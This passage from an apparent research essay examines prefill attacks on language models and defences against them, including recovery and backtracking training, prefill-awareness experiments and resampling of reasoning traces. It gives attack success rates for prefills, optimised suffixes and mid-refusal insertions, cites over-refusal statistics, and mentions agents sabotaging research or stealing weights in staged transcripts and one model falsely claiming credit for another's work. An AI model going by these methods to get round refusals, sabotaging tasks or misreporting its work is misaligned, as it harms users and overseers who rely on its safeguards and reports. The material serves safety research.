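Closing the prefill interface lowers p, the probability of a compliant opening, from 100% to the model's normal 2%. An attacker can still try to raise p with a persuasive prompt, which might, for example, get a compliant opening 30% of the time.

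| Situation | p | Harm, shallow model | Harm, deep model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefills blocked, plain request | 2% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Prefills blocked, persuasive prompt | 30% | 27.7% | 2.2% |
| Prefills allowed | 100% | 90.0% | 5.0% |

In this example, blocking prefills makes the shallow model much safer because it removes an attack that needs no skill and works nearly every time. But even with prefills blocked, each percentage point that any other method adds to p still raises harm by 0.89 points in the shallow model and by 0.04 points in the deep one.

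An attacker could also repeat the request. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of producing a compliant opening, the chance of getting at least one in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Repeated attempts make an attacker easier for a commercial provider to notice, but the developer of an open model can't watch for them.

Providers can also block an answer regardless of how it began. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate models that check both the request and the answer as Fable 5 writes it. When Anthropic ran about 440 investigations designed to elicit misuse, these classifiers handed requests to the older Opus 4.8 in more than half of the conversations. With the classifiers running, Fable 5 appeared less open to misuse than Opus 4.8 or other recent Claude models. A compliant opening may therefore no longer be enough to get help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

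The new classifiers detect particular subjects, including biology, cybersecurity and the development of advanced AI, so an agent that quietly spoils a research task might not trigger them. Closing the prefill interface also helps least in this case, because no attacker has to be involved. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a model could begin to misbehave on its own, for instance because it misunderstood what the user wanted or because small violations grew into larger ones. Its earlier actions would then be in the conversation, as if someone had inserted them.

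The institute also suggests that one misbehaving copy of a model could spread the behaviour by prefilling other copies' answers. This is speculative and would depend on how much of another copy's turn an agent can write, but the 14% figure makes it worth testing in systems where agents share their records.

The case for blocking user-written prefills is strongest against outsiders who want a direct answer to a harmful request. Blocking removes their easiest attack, and classifiers catch some of the others. It helps much less with agents that work through long tasks, and the evidence from Mythos 5 supports the view that the weakness persists. But that evidence comes from full-turn prefills and staged sabotage, so it doesn't show how Mythos 5 would respond if someone wrote the first few words of its answer.

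Blocking prefilled answers also makes it harder to find out whether a model's safety training is shallow or deep, because testing this takes far more ordinary requests than prefilled ones. Outside researchers can still run the partial-turn test on open models, but they generally need Anthropic's permission to run it on recent Claude models. The UK AI Security Institute had access that the public doesn't have, including to the probabilities that the model assigns to certain tokens.

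## Training models to turn back in the middle of an answer

An open model can resist prefilling only if it stops partway through a harmful answer, and ordinary refusal training includes almost no examples of this. Several research groups have added training examples in which a refusal follows a harmful start, and the resulting models resist prefills much better. They are less reliable when harmful text appears in a place or form that the training didn't cover.

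### Refusals that begin late

Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model on what they call safety recovery examples. Each contains a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r that follows them without any transition. The answer might begin with the first step in building a bomb and then switch to "I cannot fulfill your request". The loss is

L = 0.2 × E[ −ln P(r | x, h₁ … hₖ) ] + 0.8 × E[ −ln P(y′ | x′) ]

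where E is an average over the examples. Lowering the part with weight 0.2 makes a refusal more likely after a harmful start. This part counts only the refusal's tokens, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful ones. In half of the cases k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the rest it is a random number from 1 to 100.

The term with weight 0.8 protects the model's normal behaviour. In it, x′ is an ordinary instruction and y′ is the model's answer to it from before this training. The training used 256 harmful requests and about 160 gradient steps.

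In the two-branch example, the shallow model went on to give a harmful answer 90% of the time after a compliant opening. Recovery training is meant to lower that figure directly. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on Llama 2 before and after this training. Brackets give the set of test requests where there was more than one set.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
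| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix (HEx-PHI) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix (AdvBench) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling (HEx-PHI) | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling (MaliciousInstruct) | 84.3% | 1.0% |

In the suffix attack, a program searches for a string of characters that, when added to the request, makes the model more likely to begin by complying. In the sampling attack, the attacker collects many answers under different settings for how tokens are randomly chosen and keeps the most harmful one. Neither attack involves writing part of the model's answer, so the improvement extended beyond prefills.

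The suffix attack still worked almost one time in five. The added characters stay in the prompt while the model writes, so they may keep affecting it after the opening of the answer. An attack that disguises the request as a programming task still worked 53.5% of the time, down from 82.5%.

The model stayed about as useful as before. Its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, rose from 46.3% to 46.6%, and its GSM8K score fell from 25.5% to 25.2%. On general instructions, a judge preferred its answers to those of an older model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

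Recovery training gave only limited protection against harmful fine-tuning. Training on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original chat model, and the trigger-phrase attack still succeeded 80.0% of the time. Recovery training protected much better against the effects of harmless fine-tuning, with an attack success rate of 2.1% after training on chat summaries, compared with 23.4% for the original model.

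### How far the protection reaches

Qi and colleagues also varied the maximum length of the harmful starts in the training examples. The columns show the attack success rate after prefills of different lengths.

| Longest start in training | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens | 160 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery training | 42.1% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% |
| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 40.0% |
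| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| 50 tokens | 1.5% | 4.5% | 8.5% | 14.8% |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

A model trained on starts of up to five tokens resisted almost all five-token prefills, but 20-token prefills succeeded 30.6% of the time. Training on starts of up to 25 tokens also gave some protection against prefills longer than those in the training examples. Prefills of 160 tokens succeeded 22.7% of the time, less than half the rate for the original model.

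So the models also learned to turn back at lengths that weren't in their training examples, but less reliably the further those lengths were from the examples. Training on harmful starts of up to 100 tokens came closest to solving the problem for prefills, but it only covered answers in which the harmful text came first.

### Harmful text late in a refusal

Lyu and colleagues, whose theorem explains why refusal training concentrates on the opening of an answer, tested whether models keep refusing after a short harmful passage is inserted at a random point in a refusal. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2 went on to give a harmful answer more than 75% of the time.

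A refusal at the start therefore doesn't protect the rest of the answer. The models tended to continue whatever came last, even after many tokens of refusal. Text inserted late in an answer can affect what follows as much as text inserted at the start. The models would rarely write such text themselves, and inserting it takes the same access as prefilling, so a provider that blocks prefills also blocks this attack.

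The remedy that Lyu and colleagues propose borrows from adversarial training, in which a model practises on the inputs that currently cause it the most trouble. For each harmful request, the software puts a harmful passage at 32 random points in a refusal. It then scores each of the 32 unfinished answers by how strongly the model favours continuing the harm:

margin = H − R

The margin is H − R, where H is the average log probability per token of the harmful continuation and R is the same average for the most likely of four short refusals. Suppose that at one point the model gives each harmful token a probability of 0.5 and each refusal token 0.1. The margin there is ln 0.5 − ln 0.1, or about 1.6. If the probabilities at another point are 0.3 and 0.6, the margin is about −0.7. Training makes the refusal more likely at the first point because the margin is higher there.

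They compared this worst-case training with further training on plain refusals and with recovery training that always put 50 harmful tokens at the start. Each range in the table gives the attack success rates as the harmful text grows from 25 to 100 tokens.

| Model | Training | Harmful text late in a refusal | Harmful text at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Plain refusals | 76.6–85.8% | 75.3–84.3% |
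| Llama 2 | Recovery | 18.4–34.3% | 3.8–20.9% |
| Llama 2 | Worst-case | 2.7–5.9% | 6.5–21.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | Recovery | 18.3–35.3% | 1.3–29.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | Worst-case | 1.9–10.4% | 1.6–23.1% |
| Gemma 2 | Recovery | 13.2–24.8% | 7.1–22.6% |
| Gemma 2 | Worst-case | 0.3–6.6% | 13.8–29.2% |

Recovery training seems to transfer partially to late insertions, though Lyu and colleagues conclude that it transfers poorly. On Llama 2, it prevented between 60% and 76% of the harmful answers that plain refusal training allowed, even though none of its examples had harmful text in the middle.

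Worst-case training did much better than recovery training on late insertions, but its results on prefills were mixed. On Gemma 2 it did clearly worse when the harmful text came first, perhaps because a randomly chosen point seldom falls at the very start of a refusal. An obvious next step would be to train on both kinds of example.

Worst-case training also reduced the success rate of the optimised suffix on Llama 2 from 34.5% for the original chat model to 2.5%. This comparison doesn't show whether recovery training would have done as well. The main experiments also don't include a model trained on randomly chosen points, so they don't show how much searching for the worst point adds.

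### Deleting what the model has written

A model that turns back still leaves the harmful start in its answer. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by adding a special reset token to the vocabulary. When the model produces this token, the software discards the answer so far and shows the user only what follows. The discarded text stays in the model's context, which may help it write a safer answer.

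Base models learned to reset in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning used unsafe partial answers, each followed by the reset token and a safe answer. A safety classifier had checked that the partial answers were unsafe, so that the models wouldn't learn to reset safe ones. Preference training then favoured resetting over finishing an unsafe answer, and a safe answer over one that reset and turned unsafe.

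Supervised fine-tuning alone had little effect. Llama 3 used the reset token on 0.2% of harmful requests and gave unsafe answers to 4.8%. After preference training, it used the token on 49.9% of harmful requests and gave unsafe answers to 1.5%, compared with 5.2% for a model with the same training but no reset token. Qi and colleagues got good results from supervised examples alone, perhaps because they started with a chat model that already refused reliably.

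The reset token was most effective against prefills, which succeeded 85.0% of the time on the comparison Llama model and 2.6% of the time on the Llama model that could reset. For Gemma 2, the success rate fell from 50.4% to 11.6%. The prefills were stock phrases of agreement, and neither model had been trained specifically to resist them.

Llama reset on half of the harmful requests, though the comparison model answered only about one in twenty of them unsafely. Many resets therefore probably discarded text that was still harmless. Users waited about a second longer for the answer to appear on the harmful requests. The models almost never reset during ordinary conversations.

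Resetting also didn't guarantee a safe answer. Zhang, Chi and colleagues tested an attack that wraps the request in a long, persuasive prompt. Llama reset in 84.5% of these cases, yet the attack succeeded 37.0% of the time. Even if the 15.5% of answers without a reset were all harmful, at least 21.5% of all answers were harmful after a reset.

The method also depends on the provider's software to remove the discarded text and stop attackers from suppressing the reset token. Anyone who runs an open model controls that software, so a reset token can't replace training the model to refuse in plain text.

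*Backtracking for Safety* (2025) points out that discarding a whole answer is also wasteful if the problem is one sentence in several pages, and proposes going back only as far as the violation. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), Sel, Keshava and colleagues developed this into a command that specifies the kind of violation and the number of tokens to delete.

They first trained models on good answers with harmful passages inserted into them. A second stage used reinforcement learning, with another model checking each answer and setting the reward:

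| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe answer without deleting anything | +1 |
| Deleted a violation and continued well | +1 |
| Deleted a violation but continued badly | −0.2 |
| Deleted harmless text | −0.5 |
| Left a violation in place | −1 |

Let q be the chance that the text contains a violation, and assume that any correction succeeds. Under these rewards, leaving the text alone earns 1 − 2q on average, while deleting it earns 1.5q − 0.5. Deleting is better when q is above about 0.43, so the rewards encourage a model to delete text even when it is slightly more likely to be harmless than harmful.

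When an attacker placed harmful text in the middle of an answer, ordinary chat models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families gave harmful answers 68–81% of the time. After the supervised stage the rate fell to 3–6%, and after reinforcement learning it was 3–7%. Reinforcement learning gave no further protection against this attack, perhaps because the supervised examples already closely resembled it.

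### Practising on more varied mistakes

Recovery might generalise better if the harmful starts in training were more varied. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses varied starts in a defence meant mainly to stop attackers from erasing refusal by editing an open model's parameters. One term in its loss trains the model to refuse after a compliant opening, picked at random at each step from a set of 86. The openings range from formal to terse, and some begin a list or a heading.

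The tests used openings that weren't in the training set. A classifier scored the answers for harm from 0 to 1, and the average over eight models fell from 0.339 to 0.036. In a separate test on Qwen2.5, the original model scored 0.101. The score was 0.062 with the defence but no training on openings, and 0.022 with that training included. Training on openings therefore accounted for about half of the improvement.

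The same term also helped a defence called ReFAT, lowering its score on Qwen2.5 from 0.532 to 0.199, but that is still about twice the undefended model's score. Another defence, ART, already trains on harmful openings but still scored 0.302. Such training evidently doesn't always make up for other changes that weaken refusal.

Brugere and colleagues also measured over-refusal, or how often a model refuses harmless requests. The rate rose only from 5.1% to 6.4% on Qwen2.5, but the defended Phi-4 model refused about 22% of harmless test requests. None of the eight undefended models refused more than about 10%.

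In one extreme case, latent adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand disturbances to its activations, reduced the harm score after a prefill to 0.002 on the smallest Llama model. But that model also refused about 87% of harmless requests, and a model that refuses nearly everything will get a low harm score after a prefill too.

Even a long list of openings may not resemble the mistakes a particular model makes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-ReSET* that fixed examples cover too few of the ways reasoning can go wrong, and that a model's typical mistakes change during training. They therefore had reasoning models practise on their own mistakes.

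In this method, a guard model checks the reasoning trace token by token and marks where it becomes unsafe. The software cuts the trace at that point, stores it, and later has the model continue from there. The model receives a reward of 1 if its final answer to a harmful request is safe, or if it answers a harmless request safely without refusing, and 0 otherwise. New traces gradually replace old ones in the store, so that the model trains on mistakes close to its current behaviour.

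This reward depends on the result, not on particular wording, so the model can learn its own way of returning to a safe answer. *Self-ReSET* reports better resistance to attacks, especially unfamiliar ones, without more over-refusal or worse performance at mathematics. The guard model limits what the method can teach, because mistakes it misses never enter the store.

### What the tests covered

The methods are hard to rank, because the researchers used different models, attacks and judges. The table compares what they tested.

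| Source | Harmful text unlike the training examples | Over-refusal | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Longer starts and other kinds of attack | Ordinary tasks only | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters |
| Lyu and colleagues | Different positions and lengths | Not in the main experiments | Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, 7–9 billion |
| Zhang, Chi and colleagues | Stock compliant openings and other attacks | Ordinary conversations and needless resets | Gemma 2 and Llama 3, 2–8 billion |
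| Sel and colleagues | Mid-answer text similar to training, and other attacks | Penalty for needless deletion during training | Gemma 2 and Llama 3, up to 9 billion |
| Brugere and colleagues | New wordings of compliant openings | Two sets of harmless requests | Eight models, 1–14 billion |
| *Self-ReSET* | Unfamiliar attack prompts | One set of harmless requests | Qwen3 and two DeepSeek-R1 models, 7–8 billion |

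All of these models are small, and the newest, from the Qwen3 family, came out in 2025. The results show that training can make small open models recover much more often, but not how well current commercial models recover or whether their developers already use such training.

### A lasting aim or a second trigger

Recovery training could have taught these models a second trigger for refusal, so that certain harmful words near the start of an answer make "I cannot" likely, much as a harmful request already did. Or it could have taught them something closer to a lasting aim, so that they respond throughout an answer to whether it helps someone do harm, and stop wherever it does, however the text is worded.

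Some of the evidence suggests that this training teaches models to turn back in response to a trigger. Protection weakened when prefills were longer than the training examples and when the harmful text moved to the middle of the answer. The Llama model that reset and then complied had learned the signal for turning back but had not reliably learned to refuse afterwards.

But a narrow trigger wouldn't explain why recovery training prevented most of the harmful answers after late insertions, or why it weakened attacks that didn't alter the model's turn. The new openings that Brugere and colleagues used are weaker evidence against a narrow trigger, because they were all phrases of agreement like those in training. The models probably learned a rule of intermediate breadth, in which case a trigger and an aim differ in degree, and more varied training could broaden the rule.

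Over-refusal can help show how broad the rule is and whether it concerns harm at all. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that refusal training teaches models to react to cues in the wording of requests. Some of those cues are harmless, so the models also refuse harmless requests that contain them.

Over-refusal could also happen partway through an answer. A model trained to stop after text about explosives might abandon a history of mining. Standard over-refusal tests would miss this because they give the model a harmless request and let it write the answer from the start. Zhang, Chi and colleagues partly addressed the problem by training their models not to reset after a safe beginning.

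A better test would separate alarming words from harmful content. Testers could prefill harmless answers that contain alarming words, such as a first-aid guide describing the effects of a poison gas. They could also prefill harmful answers in bland language, in computer code, or in a language that the recovery examples didn't include. A model that had only learned alarming words as a second trigger would tend to abandon the first-aid guide and continue the bland but harmful answer, while a model with something like an aim to avoid harm would do the opposite.

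Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in model activations at the end of the prompt. Researchers could also weaken the harmfulness direction in the middle of a harmful answer, without changing the words, and see whether the model still turned back. If it didn't, its recovery would seem to depend on recognising harm, but if it did, the wording alone might be enough.

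The success of harmful fine-tuning doesn't show whether the model had an aim or only a trigger, because fine-tuning changes the parameters that produce all of the model's behaviour and so could remove either.

Most of these methods train a model to write a refusal or delete some text. A stronger test would be whether the model also recovers in ways it wasn't trained to. For example, an agent that finds sabotage in the record of its own work would have to stop, repair the damage and tell the user. If recovery training on chat answers also made agents do this, that would be good evidence that they had learned more than when to refuse.

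## Frontier models that notice or resist inserted text

Some commercial models return to what they would normally write even when the inserted text is harmless and merely conflicts with it. This gives some idea of how far into an answer a model's ordinary dispositions, apart from its training to refuse, continue to affect what it writes, and of how much prefill awareness could distort safety tests.

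In June 2026, Wang and colleagues, including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, measured prefill awareness in two ways. Detection means that the model, when asked, correctly answers that someone else wrote part of its turn. Resistance means that the model's answer moves away from the position in the inserted text, whether or not the model flags the text as foreign.

### Indie games or blockbusters

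A model that breaks off a plan to seize power may have recognised that it didn't write the plan, or it may just be refusing harmful content. Wang and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by asking models about everyday preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games. They also left out politics, where a model's training may dictate the answer. GPT-5 wrote the questions, and 1,527 remained after duplicates were removed. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions it answered the same way across seven different wordings. Claude Opus 4.5, which still accepted prefilled answers, had 652 such stable preferences.

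They then inserted text arguing for the option the model did not prefer, either in the reasoning trace, at the start of the answer or in an earlier turn. The inserted reasoning leaned towards that option, and the 25-word answer opening committed to it. Both stopped mid-sentence. The inserted earlier turn was a complete answer, and the user then asked for a final decision. For comparison, they also inserted text arguing for the option the model already preferred.

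Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had written all of its earlier text, and allowed only a fixed one-line reply without reasoning. GPT-5 judged which option the model had ended on and counted hedging away from the inserted position as resistance, so a model could be scored as resisting without returning to its original choice.

### Noticing without returning, and returning without noticing

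Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the opposing insertions, depending on their position, and never denied writing text that it had written.

| Place of the inserted text | Detected | Detected, but went along with it | Resisted without detecting | Resisted in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 34% | 11% | 25% | 48.6% |
| First 25 words of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% | about 19% |
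| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% | about 33% |

The two approximate totals are calculated from the other columns. The total for the first 25 words may be too high, because a later analysis in the same paper covers only 74 resisting answers of that kind, about 11% of the questions.

When text was inserted at the start of its answer, Opus 4.5 usually went along with it, even if it could later identify the text as foreign. When the text was inserted in an earlier turn, the model more often changed its answer but still accepted the earlier one as its own. Across all eight models, insertion places and directions of argument, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

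The detection figures are low estimates, since the model had to reply without reasoning. Under the strongest prompting that Wang and colleagues tried, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the insertions in the reasoning trace. The test's artificial format probably helped. Outsiders can't write in Claude's real reasoning trace, so the researchers put a visible thinking tag at the start of the answer and wrote the false reasoning after it. In this condition, 97% of Opus 4.5's explanations for its detections cited an unusual structure, mostly this tag.

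When text was inserted at the start of the answer, 77% of the explanations cited a voice unlike the model's own, and 57% cited a claim to an experience or preference that the model doesn't have, such as a taste for chewy gummies.

Warning Opus 4.5 in advance that someone might have inserted text raised its resistance by 17 to 45 percentage points. The warning also told the model not to let such text steer it, so the gain doesn't come from suspicion alone. But when the earlier turn was the model's own, the warning increased the rate at which it abandoned its position from 1% to 12%.

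### Style and preference have different effects

Wang and colleagues separated the effect of wording from that of opinion by having other models rewrite the insertions in their own style while keeping the argument. For Opus 4.5, another model's wording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7, which would raise a detection rate of 20% to about 54%. Arguing against Opus 4.5's preference multiplied the odds by only 1.7.

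Wording that wasn't the model's own had almost no effect on whether it resisted the inserted text. When the text argued against the model's preference, the odds of resistance rose by a factor of 32 for Opus 4.5 and at least 6.5 for each of the other seven models. Part of this effect follows from how resistance is defined, because resisting text that agrees with the model would mean abandoning an answer it had given seven times out of seven. Still, the small effect of wording makes it unlikely that models resist text merely because they didn't write it.

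Two further experiments support the same division between detection and resistance. In the first, resistance rose steeply the more consistently Opus 4.5 had chosen an option beforehand, while detection stayed about the same. In the second, the model writing the insertions was given five of Opus 4.5's own answers to imitate. Detection fell from 34%, 35% and 9% in the three places to 6%, 0% and 0%, and resistance fell by less.

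Style doesn't affect detection in every model. Gemini 3 Flash was no better at detecting insertions whose wording was foreign to it, but its odds of detection were 3.7 times higher when the insertion opposed its preference. Four of the eight models detected almost nothing in the main tests, though at least one of them could detect insertions when the style was strange enough. Gemma 3 disowned 1% of insertions written in capitals with many exclamation marks, and 96% of those written in a cutesy internet dialect full of stutters and "uwu".

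### How far a preference reaches into an answer

In one trial, the inserted text praised colour-coded folders and broke off after "in ways that text labels simply". Opus 4.5 wrote "cannot match", which the sentence more or less required, but returned to its usual preference in the next sentence, writing "Actually, I'd lean toward text labels".

A disposition that can do this affects more than the opening tokens, unlike the shallow model's refusal in the two-branch example. But after 25 inserted words, Opus 4.5 went along with the position they expressed in roughly four out of five cases, so the opening still had the stronger influence.

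Opus 4.5 resisted nearly half of the insertions in its reasoning, but that doesn't show that a preference is stronger in the reasoning. The false reasoning only favoured an option, whereas the 25-word opening already stated a choice. The model also wrote the first words of its answer itself after the false reasoning. In one case, the false reasoning favoured knitting a scarf over folding origami. Opus 4.5 finished the sentence in favour of yarn, ended its reasoning and chose origami.

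Wang and colleagues repeated the test on more serious preferences, using 331 questions about ethics and about whether the model would endorse statements such as one that made the model's own power the highest priority. Resistance to false reasoning rose from 48.7% to 86.8% in Opus 4.5 and from 30.1% to 66.3% in Gemini 3 Flash. Detection didn't improve in the same way, and for Opus 4.5 it fell almost to chance.

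When Opus 4.5 objected openly in these cases, it blamed a loaded question or treated the inserted text as its own mistake. In one case, an inserted turn condemned waking a niece for school. Opus 4.5 then approved of waking her and called its first response "overthinking it to an absurd degree". A model can therefore firmly reject a position while still treating the argument for it as its own.

These results don't establish that behavioural training produced the preferences. Developers are unlikely to have trained Opus 4.5 to favour origami, and the study didn't include base models, which might also return to the more common choice. The high resistance on ethical questions is consistent with character training affecting more than the opening of an answer, but many of those questions have an obvious answer, and a model could return to it for that reason alone.

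In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing the training itself, because they created the traits they measured. They trained three open models of four to eight billion parameters to adopt 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving and deliberately harmful ones. In the first stage, called distillation, they used preference training to favour a larger model's in-character answers over the smaller model's normal ones. They then fine-tuned each model on 12,000 texts it had written in character, some describing itself and others recording conversations with a copy of itself.

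To test how deep the persona went, they had the original model answer a question in its ordinary style, then asked the trained model to "Tell me more". A classifier then predicted the persona from the second answer. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of cases it finds with the share of its identifications that are correct, and has a maximum of 1.

| Model | Distillation only | Both stages |
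|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

After distillation alone, the models more often slipped back into the tone of the earlier turn. They kept the persona much better after the second stage, which trained them on self-written texts. Maiya and colleagues did not compare this stage with the same amount of extra distillation, so some of the improvement may come from more training.

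This test resembles the earlier-turn condition for Opus 4.5, where resistance was only about 33%, but the two figures aren't comparable. A sarcastic follow-up to a neutral answer changes the tone without contradicting anything, whereas Opus 4.5 had to reverse a choice it appeared to have made. The trained models also wrote the whole second answer themselves. The experiment therefore shows that a trained character can persist after a turn the model didn't write, but not whether it would return partway through a sentence the model didn't start.

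### Disowning a single word

Opus 4.5's explanations mostly cite clues that any careful reader could find in the text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) examines a clue that only the model has, its own activations from before the inserted text.

Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say it or said it by accident. The models typically called it an accident.

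In other trials he added a steering vector for "bread" to the activations while the model processed the original sentence, before the inserted word. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted "bread" as intentional, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Adding the vector after the inserted word, during the follow-up question, did not have this effect, and neither did using a vector for a different word. The effect of timing suggests that the model checks the word against what its earlier activations had predicted, rather than judging only from the finished text.

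Each condition used 50 sentence-word pairs. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, but Lindsey calls the introspective abilities in the study highly unreliable. Lindsey tested one harmless word at a time and asked the model about it afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show that a model uses the same check to change course while it is writing.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) used prefills to get harmful answers from ten open models, then asked Lindsey's question about whether the models had intended those answers. None of the models reliably denied intending them, and the results changed when the researchers asked about tampering instead. Removing the refusal direction from the models' parameters almost eliminated the difference between how they treated prefilled and natural answers. Much of what looked like recognition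 was therefore probably a reaction to harmful content. Wang and colleagues asked about games and folders because of the same ambiguity. Training the models to report prefills more accurately made most of them easier to attack with prefills, which is further evidence that detecting prefills doesn't by itself make a model resist them.

### What a staged transcript can measure

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models continue misconduct already under way, as in the sabotage experiment on Claude Mythos 5. They took 500 synthetic transcripts in which AI agents did things like stealing model weights or sabotaging research, cut each one off somewhere in its last quarter, and let the model take one more turn. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct about 94% of the time, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku.

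They also asked each model whether it had written the earlier messages, and Opus 4.5 denied writing them in 88% of the transcripts. If a model behaves better when it attributes the misconduct to someone else, the test will overstate its safety. For example, if Opus 4.5 stopped the misconduct 95% of the time when it denied writing the messages and 60% of the time when it accepted them as its own, its test score would be 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.12 × 0.60, or about 91%. After misconduct that it really had begun, it would stop only 60% of the time.

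Those two stopping rates are invented, and the bias could also be in the opposite direction. A model might continue a staged record because it treats the situation as unreal. The same uncertainty affects the sabotage results for Claude Mythos 5.

It is doubtful that awareness changes behaviour this much. On the ethical questions, Opus 4.5 resisted most of the false reasoning but detected almost none of it, so a model can resist inserted text without recognising it. Models also seldom mention an insertion unless asked. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same conversations, some with one of the assistant's turns replaced. When asked to rate how suspicious a turn was, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.80 at detecting replaced turns, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When only asked to continue, every model mentioned tampering less than 1% of the time, and replacing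 a turn barely changed how often they carried on as normal. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier post by Africa, Souly and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, also called the ability shallow, inconsistent and rarely spontaneous. However, a model could act on a suspicion without mentioning it.

The 88% figure is also hard to interpret because it has no control. There were no transcripts in which Opus 4.5 had itself behaved so badly, so we don't know how often it would disown its own misconduct. On ordinary coding tasks, Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of the successful work it had done itself. A high rate can therefore reflect a tendency to answer "not me" to this question.

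To allow for such habits, Wang and colleagues used balanced accuracy:

½ × [ P("me" | own text) + P("not me" | foreign text) ]

A model that always denies writing the text scores 50%, the same as guessing. With a basic question, Opus 4.6 scored 54% on the coding transcripts. When the question explained prefill attacks and listed clues to look for, its score rose to 86%. Scores also varied more with the task than they should if the models had a general ability to recognise their own text. Opus 4.5 scored 80% with the basic question on coding but only 52% on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41% on coding and 74% on chats.

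Some models were also more likely to claim work as their own when it had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro took credit for a bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and wrote, "I remember the whole thinking process."

In other cases, the testing software revealed which text had been inserted. When it reloaded saved conversations, it sometimes attached a tag to messages from GPT-5.2. The tested model could see these tags, but people reading the transcripts in the software's viewer couldn't. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tags as evidence that the text wasn't its own. Removing the tags cut the rate at which Opus 4.5 disowned chat transcripts from 34% to 10%, but the rate on coding tasks rose by about eight points.

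Testers can find and remove such tags by checking the exact text that reaches the model. They could also rewrite each misaligned transcript in the tested model's own style, which greatly reduced detection in the preference tests. If the model then continued the misconduct more often, its earlier good behaviour probably depended on recognising that it had not written the text.

The problem is probably smaller for the prefill experiments on Llama 2 and other older open models. In the preference tests, Gemma 3, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 detected almost none of the ordinary insertions. But they returned to their own preferences far more often when the inserted text opposed those preferences than when it agreed with them, so a forced opening doesn't fully determine the answer even in these models.

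## Reasoning traces, where the decision comes later

A chat model that answers at once has to start refusing or complying within its first few words. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, and in principle it could change course at any of them. Two experiments show that the start of the trace can matter. Zhang and colleagues edited a single early token of one model's reasoning, which made many more of its outputs safe. In the other experiment, brief steering before a long mathematics solution could determine the form of the solution's last line. Neither experiment compared the start with positions hundreds or thousands of tokens later. Researchers mostly make that comparison with a method called resampling.

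### Cutting a trace and continuing it many times

In resampling, researchers cut a trace at some position, let the model continue from there many times, and count the final outcomes. They then keep one more token or sentence and repeat the process. If the outcomes change, the added text affected them.

Here is an invented trace for a borderline request, with 100 continuations from each point where the trace is cut. The last column is the standard deviation, √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of continuations that are refusals.

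| Text kept | Refusals | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 50% | 0.50 |
| Prompt and sentence 1 | 52% | 0.50 |
| Prompt and sentences 1–2 | 49% | 0.50 |
| Prompt and sentences 1–3 | 95% | 0.22 |
| Prompt and sentences 1–4 | 96% | 0.20 |

Before the third sentence, the model has about an even chance of refusing, and after it the model nearly always refuses. The KL divergence between the outcome distributions before and after that sentence is 0.86, compared with less than 0.001 for the first sentence.

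The small changes in the table are noise, because with 100 continuations a share near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points. With 16 continuations, the error is 12.5 points. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) used 16 continuations per cut for three reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks, and could reliably detect only 2.3–24.0% of the differences between neighbouring steps. Small samples are enough to detect a decisive sentence but miss many small influences.

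Unlike prefilling, resampling uses only text the model wrote itself. This is an advantage because models sometimes resist reasoning that someone else has altered. However, resampling only covers continuations the model is fairly likely to write, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if an attacker forced an unlikely one.

### Forking tokens

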